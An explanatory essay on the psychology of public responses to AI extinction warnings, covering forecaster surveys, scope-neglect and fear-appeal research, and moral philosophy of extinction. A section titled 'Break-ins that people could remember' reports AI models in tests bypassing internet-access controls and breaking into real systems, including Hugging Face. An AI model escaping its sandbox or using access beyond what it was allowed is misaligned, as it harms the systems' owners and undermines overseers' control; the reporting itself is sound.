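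In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, talked with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) about which of the two groups to trust. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on ordinary political questions over short periods. Experts may understand a fast-changing technology better. Karger also warned that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates, because hardly anyone has tested how well people predict very unlikely events. If a thousand events each have a one-in-a-million chance, most likely none will happen, and a forecaster who said one in a billion will look as accurate as one who correctly said one in a million.

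The participants may also be unusual. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks to take part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

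By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is some reason to favor the experts' forecasts on the speed of AI progress. It is much less reason to favor their forecasts on extinction, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

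The superforecasters spent four months discussing the risks with experts, with prizes for persuasive explanations, so ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain their low figure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. If well-informed people with good forecasting records can stay below 0.4%, a member of the public who gives the same answer isn't necessarily biased. That person may have reached it for worse reasons, though. On the short-term questions, the educated public scored at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

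A later project recruited 22 people with more extreme views. The worried half gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical half gave 0.1%. Karger's team looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring the two sides closer together. They expected the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

But the two groups agreed on more than those numbers show. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. After dozens of hours of study, these skeptics also said "not yet," but they still thought the danger was real.

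### Break-ins that people could remember

Since July 2026, people have been able to point to real examples of AI getting out of control, rather than films. That month, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised some of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it later found a fourth case. Jacob Coxon said incidents like the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out, Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

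Coxon found the break-ins persuasive examples, but other people may not remember them, or may remember them as examples of something else. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had "generally been security incidents" and that better security might be a more attainable first step. Someone who thinks of the Hugging Face breach as ordinary hacking may not recall it when they think about extinction.

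The research on floods suggests another possibility. If people expect future floods to be no worse than the worst recent one, they could respond to a break-in at a start-up by expecting only more break-ins at start-ups. They would take AI more seriously as a nuisance without thinking it any more likely to kill them.

Most Americans told CBS News that September that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They may have been thinking of the break-ins, or of Coxon's post or *The Terminator*. A pollster could test whether the break-ins come to mind by asking people, without giving examples, to name something an AI system has done against its makers' wishes. Another survey could remind a random half of its respondents about the Hugging Face breach before asking everyone to estimate the probability of extinction. If the reminded half gave higher estimates, that would suggest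 people consider the breach relevant but don't think of it unprompted.

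## Why extinction does not feel much worse than a smaller disaster

People can think extinction is fairly likely and still give it little weight because of scope neglect, which means their concern barely grows with the number of deaths. The best-known evidence of scope neglect comes from a survey about ducks and geese. But someone who understands the scale of extinction can also judge it only somewhat worse than a smaller disaster, because they care mainly about the people who would die.

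### What people would pay to save birds

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to base their damages claim partly on surveys of what people would pay to protect nature, so it hired economists to test whether such surveys work. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe the tests in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. In one survey, they asked 1,205 adults in two Georgia shopping malls how much their households would pay, through higher prices, to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating birds land and die.

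A third of the people read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, a third read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. After the economists removed protest answers and implausibly large sums, the average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The median offer was $25 in every group. The average offer to save 200,000 birds was 10% higher than the average offer to save 2,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

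Economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for more of something they want, not how much more, so the offers need not rise a hundredfold, from $80 for 2,000 birds to $8,000 for 200,000. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass the simpler test of whether people would offer more to save more birds, and was surprised when it failed.

The economist Richard Carson, who defends such surveys, points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who wanted the population to survive, and didn't much mind about individual birds, had little reason to pay more for 2% than for 1%. This explanation would not apply to human extinction, where the share is 100%.

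The results also depend on a few very large offers. When Schkade and Payne repeated the survey with about 30 people per group, the averages were $84, $62 and $122. After Carson dropped the two highest offers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, rising with the number of birds as theory predicts.

Each person in these surveys saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists Exxon hired, later pointed out that shoppers have an easier task than survey respondents because they can compare alternatives. People who read a warning about AI are more like the survey respondents, since a headline about extinction rarely appears next to one about a disaster a hundredth of the size.

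Later surveys have mixed results. Of 111 studies of environmental goods up to 2016, 54% did not show that people would pay more for a larger benefit. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argue in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that the usual test is weak because it checks only whether payments rise, not whether they rise enough. In nine of 21 studies with suitable data, making the benefit ten times larger would raise payments by about a quarter or less.

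### What a payment measures

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that people in these surveys are paying for moral satisfaction. Agreeing to help 2,000 birds feels about as good as agreeing to help 200,000. If they are right, the $80 is a poor measure of how much people value the birds.

Carson replies that economists need not care why people would pay, as long as they really would. He also argues that people offer different sums for different things. Florida fishermen offered an average of 65 cents for a plan that would let them catch more of one fish, while people with rheumatoid arthritis offered $5,000 for a treatment. Respondents may also doubt that a program can deliver something very large. If so, they might offer less for a big promise than for a small one, even though they would value the result more.

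Kahneman's best-known example was weaker than he suggested. He reported that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, but Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%.

Someone who would pay $50 to help prevent extinction, and the same amount to help prevent a disaster that kills a million people, may be numb to the difference. But they may also think that $50 is all they can afford, or that neither program would work. Asking people directly how bad extinction would be is a better way to learn their view than asking how much they would pay to prevent it.

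### Psychic numbing and the single victim

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people become numb as the number of victims grows. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, 2015) describes one version of this idea, in which each life saved seems worth less than the one before. If so, the billionth death would add almost nothing to how bad a disaster feels.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people saw more benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when fewer lives were at risk overall. Saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 would therefore seem better than saving 1,000 out of a million. When asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, people set a much higher minimum for diseases with more potential victims.

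The first of these findings has not held up well. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat one of the original studies three times and found the opposite pattern each time. The database classes the overall replication as mixed.

Slovic and others have also studied the identified victim effect, in which people do more for one person with a name and a face than for a crowd of strangers. *Compassion Fade* describes an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov asked people to help pay to treat either one sick child or eight, for the same total cost. People tended to feel more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group. But when other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans and imaginary donations, neither the number of children nor identifying them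 made a detectable difference.

Other studies have also found little evidence that identifying a victim makes people help more. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. A later analysis that allowed for unpublished failures put it at 0.002. A well-known 2007 paper by Slovic and two colleagues reported that teaching people about the effect made them give less to identified victims and no more to anyone else. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists only one replication of that paper, which found no identified victim effect. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate.

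Given these replications, the lack of a named victim is a weak explanation for why people stay calm about AI. Naming a victim might make a warning more moving without changing what people do about it.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the death of everyone is the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between the two wars.

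A war that killed 99% of today's population would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the rest would add 80 million deaths, about a hundredth as many. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between that war and one that killed everyone. He thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, extinction would prevent more than a million lives for every person now alive.

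We can't tell from Parfit's question whether someone who disagrees with him is numb to large numbers or doesn't count people who have yet to be born. People who leave out future generations may disagree with him even if they count the deaths correctly. Scope neglect would lead to the same answer, because the last 80 million deaths would feel like very little after 7.92 billion.

### Zebras, sterilization and a perfect future

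In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to the public in studies of about 2,500 people. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. People first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

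Randomly chosen groups read different versions:

- In the basic version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's people.
- In the zebra version, it kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilization version, nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- The reminder version repeats the basic one and asks people to consider the long-term consequences. It explains that humanity could recover from losing 80% and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
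- In the perfect-future version, humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression unless everyone is killed. If 80% die, it recovers first.

The table shows what share of the people in each group who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups.

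| Version | Britain (1,251 people) | US (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential risk supporters (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. About four in five members of the public thought that losing the first 80% was the bigger step.

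Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for the victims that they pay little attention to anything else. That feeling should be weaker when the victims are zebras, or when people are sterilized rather than killed, and more people did find extinction uniquely bad in those versions. The sterilization result is less certain, since the increase among Americans from 19% to 29% could be due to chance. The zebra result may also have occurred because years of hearing about endangered animals have taught people to think of zebras as a species.

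The reminder doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people hadn't been thinking about the distant future. But respondents also learned from it that humanity could recover. Someone who had assumed that losing 80% of the population would end civilization would have seen little more to lose from extinction, and could reasonably change their answer after reading the reminder. Even with it, half of the British respondents and three in five of the Americans still thought the loss of the first 80% mattered more.

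Describing the future as perfect changed people's answers the most. Most people evidently do care about what would happen after the catastrophe if they expect it to be wonderful, but few expect that. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, with an average answer of 4.5 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Some of the people who gave the usual answer to the basic version may have thought about the future and not expected much of it.

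The supporters of existential risk reduction needed little prompting. Their view of extinction may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned it there, since Parfit's argument is well known among people who work on these risks.

The pattern held in Britain, the United States and Oxford, and the researchers registered their plans for the two larger studies in advance, but the same team ran all the studies. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the main later work, shares an author with the earlier studies and does not repeat Parfit's comparison.

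### Do people think humanity deserves to survive?

Yudkowsky proposed a different explanation in his 2008 chapter. He thought disasters far larger than any in history trigger a separate mode of thinking. He wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about extinction and say that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He based this on conversations he had observed, not on a study.

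Few people say extinction would be good. Coleman and colleagues asked two groups of Americans and one group of Chinese people whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, and between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good. The remaining 21% to 27% said neither, which is surprisingly many given that the event would probably kill them or their children. Some of them may have had a thought like the one Yudkowsky describes, but they may instead have imagined a painless decline in births or felt unable to judge.

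In the basic version of Schubert and colleagues' study, 34% of the Oxford students did not rank no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst. When the scenario included a perfect future, only 15% departed from that order. If some of the 34% preferred extinction to a ruined world, it was apparently because they expected humanity's future to go badly, not because of what they thought humanity deserved.

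None of this tests whether extinction makes people think in a different way. Researchers could test this by asking randomly chosen groups about the death of everyone in a city, in a country or on Earth, and whether the victims deserved to survive. If Yudkowsky is right, people would start to say no only when the disaster became enormous.

### A bad outcome that ranks sixth of eight

Most people think extinction would be bad, but they put several other problems ahead of it. When asked only about extinction, 63% of the Americans in one of Coleman's surveys agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this, several times the share that Jones's formula gives for AI alone. But when other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness,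 and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for it to be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above people's estimates of the actual chance, which were 5% and 15%.

If scope neglect caused the low ranking, making the size of the disaster more obvious should raise that ranking. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, a random half first said how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before preventing this became the top priority. They then answered the same question about everyone in the world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people did respond to the difference in size. But thinking about the city first had no detectable effect on how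 they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care and education.

In another experiment, people received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most learned the method, but the trained group ranked extinction no higher than an untrained group did. The trained group's median estimate of the probability of extinction was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. If so, explaining the scale of an AI catastrophe could change what people say about it without changing how they rank it.

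### People who would die and people who would never live

Parfit's answer depends on the moral claim that preventing future people from existing is a great loss. Many philosophers reject this claim. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality requires us to make people happy but not to make more happy people. Someone who dies in a war loses the rest of their life, but if a person is never conceived, there is no one to suffer the loss. Similarly, most of us don't think that a couple who decide against having a child have wronged that child, however happy it would have been.

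A catastrophe that kills 80% of today's population would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add 1.6 billion. On Narveson's view, the first step is therefore four times as bad as the second. Most of the public also judged the first step to be worse, and calling that judgment a bias assumes that Narveson is wrong.

His view is hard to reconcile with what most people think about creating a child who would only suffer, which is that it would be wrong. If future misery counts against creating someone, it isn't obvious why future happiness shouldn't count in favor. Parfit added a second difficulty, called the non-identity problem. A policy that uses up the world's resources would also change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people living in poverty two centuries later would owe their existence to the policy, so it would not have made any of them worse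 off. If an act is wrong only when it harms particular people, it is hard to explain what is wrong with this policy.

The opposite view is no easier to accept. If every additional happy life makes the world better, then a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The view would also make it hard to justify spending much on the poor or sick today if the same money could slightly raise the chance of trillions of future lives.

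A person can also take a position in between and give future people some weight, but less than the living. Others might regret the end of science, art and everything else earlier generations worked on, without thinking any unborn person is a victim. The people Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave three main reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died.

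The public doesn't seem to hold either philosophical view firmly. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the neutral answer that fits Narveson's view. But in Britain, the promise of a perfect future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 77%, and someone who gave no weight to future people should not care much how good the distant future will be. Narveson's view could explain the answers of people who would not find extinction uniquely bad even if the future were perfect. Many of the others' usual answers probably depend on what they happened to think about or how they expected the future to turn out. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test how far a preference for people already alive explains their own results.

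Even if only living people matter, extinction would kill all of them. Jones included only living people in his formula, and in most of his scenarios it still justified spending on AI safety. Narveson's view can justify thinking that killing everyone is only a little worse than killing 80% of people, but it can't justify reacting to both as calmly as to a plane crash.

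## When frightening messages lead to avoidance

Some people may stay calm about a warning of extinction because the thought is so frightening that they avoid it. If so, a scarier warning could make them care less. Others may stop thinking about a danger because they see nothing useful to do about it, which can be sensible. An observer would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

### Two judgments about one headline

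A fear appeal is a message meant to change what people do by frightening them. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which high school students heard lectures on tooth decay. The most frightening lecture changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions to anxiety that Janis and Feshbach identified. People stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or forgot the message and played down the threat.

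*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain such failures. In this model, people first judge the threat. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they feel little fear and ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become frightened and then judge efficacy, meaning whether anything can be done and whether they can help do it. HC3's *The Extended Parallel Processing Model*, a guide for health campaigns, divides each judgment into two beliefs. The table compares a message recommending a tetanus vaccine with a headline that gives a one-in-ten chance of human extinction from AI.

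| The reader's question | Tetanus message | Extinction headline |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? (severity) | It could kill me | It would kill everyone |
| Could it happen to me? (susceptibility) | Yes, if I have a dirty wound | Yes, with a chance of one in ten |
| Would the recommended action work? (response efficacy) | Yes, the vaccine prevents tetanus | No recommended action |
| Could I do it? (self-efficacy) | Yes, in one visit to a clinic | Nothing to try |

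People who think a threat is serious and believe they can do something about it try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who think it is serious but see nothing they can do try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated or attack the person who warned them. Witte attributes these reactions to fear, not to the belief that the threat is serious, so a reader can take a danger seriously without becoming defensive.

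Suppose a reader believes the headline and is frightened by it. If the article doesn't suggest anything to do, the reader has to rely on their existing beliefs about whether acting would help. Someone who thinks politicians respond to letters might write one. Someone who thinks a few companies will decide the matter whatever voters want might conclude that scientists always exaggerate, and scroll on. Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 may have made that reaction more likely, because he added that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Readers could easily infer that they can't do anything if even the experts don't know what to do.

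Many readers probably never reach the stage of judging efficacy. In Rethink Priorities' polling, most US adults worried little about AI in daily life, and fear control can't explain the reactions of people who aren't afraid. Under the model, these people need a stronger warning, while readers who are already frightened need a useful action to take. But a reader who has suppressed their fear would also report little worry. Unless researchers measure fear while people are reading, almost any calm reader can be made to fit the model, as either unafraid or suppressing fear.

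### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations when the message told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't.

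Efficacy therefore seems to help, as Witte predicted, but messages without it still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, although ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* warns that they can if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages also worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, which is evidence against the old idea that too much fear makes people stop listening.

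Efficacy plays a larger role in stricter tests. Many experiments vary only the threat, or measure only what people say they will do. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found just six that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behavior. In those six, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Witte and Mike Allen had earlier concluded in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) that strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. A message could provoke such reactions in some people and still have a positive average effect if it persuaded more people than it put off.

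*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons to examine whether it helps to tell people that the recommended action works, or that they are able to take it. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). However, only one of the 84 papers had varied the information about ability by itself, so it may matter more than these figures suggest. If the result holds for AI, telling people how easy it is to write to a politician will achieve little unless they also believe that such letters change something.

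### Risks that nobody controls alone

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, and health advice usually protects the person who follows it. A condom lowers its user's risk of HIV even if nobody else uses one, whereas a letter about AI protects nobody unless many other people also act and governments respond.

Environmental messages are a closer comparison. Their average effect in Bigsby and Albarracín's review was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment or society, perhaps because they included changes in attitude, while Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals changed attitudes more than intentions.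 The only study in that review to measure behavior found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

The extinction headline also differs from nearly all the messages in these reviews because it doesn't recommend an action. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a warning of what will happen to people who don't follow the message's advice. Even the messages they classed as "without efficacy" mostly told people to do something, but didn't say that it would work or that they could manage it. The finding that such messages don't backfire is therefore weaker evidence that a headline with no advice won't backfire.

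Participants in an experiment also read what the researcher gives them, whereas at home they can skip a frightening article. These experiments therefore miss anyone who avoids the subject from the start.

More encouragingly for campaigners, fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended doing something once (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated behavior (0.21). If this applies to AI, a frightening message could get people to sign a petition even if it couldn't keep them campaigning for years.

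### Dire climate warnings and a just world

Two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer are the best-known evidence that a frightening message about a global risk can backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, they proposed that dire warnings about climate change threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly. A disaster that harms innocent children is hard to reconcile with that belief, so some people hold on to the belief by doubting the disaster.

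The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley students rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." They then read an article that began with the same climate data but ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became less skeptical.

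The two endings differed in how frightening they were and in whether they offered solutions, so either difference could have caused the result. If the solutions mattered most, the experiment supports Witte's model as much as it supports the theory about justice.

In the second experiment, half of 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences about justice, and everyone then watched a video of children in danger from climate change. The volunteers who had read about justice became more skeptical and less willing to reduce their emissions. But the sample was very small, and other well-known experiments that used scrambled sentences to influence people have failed to replicate.

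Later climate research doesn't show that frightening messages generally backfire. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other. However, none of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. This looks more like a willingness to take only easy actions than like denial.

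Hopeful messages can also weaken people's motivation to act. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that good news about carbon emissions made people less distressed but no more confident that action would work. The less distressed people were also less motivated to reduce emissions. Describing solutions therefore helps only if people don't take it to mean that someone else has already solved the problem.

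People who believe in a just world might find it especially hard to accept that AI could cause human extinction, since extinction would kill people who had nothing to do with building AI. But Feinberg and Willer's experiments are too small to give much confidence in that prediction.

### Not wanting to know

Information avoidance is the choice not to learn something even when it is free and easy to find. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness with no cure, choose not to take the genetic test that would show whether they will develop it. A positive result could help them plan, but it would also bring years of dread. Someone who avoids articles about human extinction from AI may be making a similar choice because they suspect the danger is real.

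Experts can avoid a subject too. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, written by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio on why he took so long to worry about AI. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said. He thought it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and that he was protecting his pride in it. He had more power to influence AI than almost anyone, and giving him something to do would not have removed his reason for avoiding the subject.

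### Do reminders of death make people turn away?

PauseAI also suggests that people deny the danger because they can't bear to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues base a similar claim on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by valuing themselves and believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. When something reminds them of death, they defend those beliefs more strongly.

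In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, while the others averaged $50. The researchers concluded that thinking about death had made the judges harsher toward someone who broke their society's rules.

Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it provokes the same kind of defense. They think people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to face it. But the judges did not have to accept or reject any information about death. Extinction would also destroy the nation and the descendants that, according to the theory, console people, so it isn't clear what the theory predicts in that case.

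The basic effect also failed to replicate in a large test. In an earlier experiment, Americans who wrote about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Many Labs 4 (Klein et al., 2022) repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. The effect didn't appear in the laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice or in those that designed their own version.

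Armand Chatard and two other psychologists, including one of the theory's founders, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and reported that the effect appeared once they excluded those laboratories. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analyzed the data in many ways. Most analyses favored no effect, and their estimates of its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in two further experiments in Norway and the United States.

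Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory differently, using the 89 samples in their review in which the message mentioned death. One prediction is that mentioning death weakens a message asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. Such messages had an effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. The difference was in the predicted direction, but it wasn't reliable, and only six samples had no mention of death. Two other predictions also failed. None of these tests measured whether people defended their worldview, so they are less direct evidence than Many Labs 4.

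Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that made the public take the issue more seriously. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it means people can respond to a story about mass death if they can easily imagine it. The problem with AI warnings would then be that the danger is unfamiliar, and fear of death would explain much less.

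People may still dislike thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on families who find it hard to discuss dying even when a relative has cancer. Campaigners can take that reluctance seriously without relying on terror management theory.

### When doing nothing makes sense

Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, as in Kosonen's example, and that every dollar helps equally. Someone who gives $100 then lowers the chance by one in a trillion. If they value their own life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, the extra safety is worth a thousandth of a cent to them, so they should keep the $100 if they care only about their own survival.

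If 100 million people each gave $100, the chance of extinction would fall by one in 10,000. That would be worth $1,000 to each of them, ten times what they gave. But each person would be almost as well protected if they kept their money and everyone else gave. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it can leave everyone worse off even when nobody is in denial or has misjudged the danger.

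The same reasoning applies to attention. Reading enough about AI to form a good opinion could take weeks, and one better-informed vote is very unlikely to change the outcome. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that this can make it rational for voters to remain ignorant.

The calculation changes for someone who cares about other people. Reducing the risk by one in a trillion for each of eight billion people saves 0.008 lives in expectation. If that costs $100, the cost per life saved is $12,500, a small fraction of the $10 million benchmark. Altruistic people who accept these numbers have a strong reason to give, unless they know of a better use for the money. But the numbers are very uncertain, and people who doubt that the spending would reduce the risk at all don't have that reason. PauseAI tells readers that writing letters, protesting and donating have "a real impact," a claim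 that is much harder to check than the claim that a vaccine prevents tetanus.

Powerlessness doesn't fully explain what people tell pollsters. In The Argument's poll, only about 7% of voters who expect extinction named AI as a top issue, even though naming it takes no effort. Some of them may have named problems they thought the government could solve. Others may have cared more about something else without feeling powerless or being in denial.

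### Telling denial from a reasonable decision

Surveys that ask whether people feel anxious or helpless about AI can't show whether fear makes them avoid the issue. A frightened person who has given up would say they feel helpless, and so would a calm person who has correctly concluded that they can't do much. A finding that helpless people do less about AI would therefore fit either explanation.

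People's beliefs about the danger are more informative. A frightening message with no solution should lower their estimate of the risk if they are controlling their fear through denial, but leave it unchanged or raise it if they merely see no point in acting. Polls give some evidence against widespread denial, since many Americans say extinction is a real possibility and large majorities support safety rules for AI. But people can accept a danger when a pollster asks about it and still avoid thinking about it at other times.

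A stronger test would randomly assign people to read the same warning either alone or with an action that experts consider effective. Learning about the action might lead people who had been suppressing their fear to admit that the danger is greater than they had said. Those who had been acting rationally would become more willing to help, but they would have no reason to raise their estimate of the danger. If anything, they should lower it, because a problem with a workable solution is less dangerous. Higher estimates in the group that read about the action would therefore be good evidence of denial.

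Researchers could also vary how much difference one person makes. They might tell some participants that a $10 donation will be one of millions, and others that it will release $10,000 from a larger donor. People who had held back because their contribution seemed too small to matter should give more in the second case. Those who can't bear to think about extinction would still want to avoid the subject, which researchers could measure by offering everyone a choice between a free article on AI risk and one on something unrelated.

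## How trust, other people and competing worries affect the response

Few people who read that AI could kill everyone can check the reasoning, so most judge the warning partly by who gives it. They also notice whether other people seem alarmed, and many already have plenty of other worries. Relying on this information isn't always a bias, since a careful person would use some of it too.

### Judging a warning by its source

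In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, on whether atomic submarines were practical, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% of students moved toward an article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because the students remembered the claims better than their sources.

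A speaker's interests matter as well as their knowledge. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for tougher courts than for more lenient ones.

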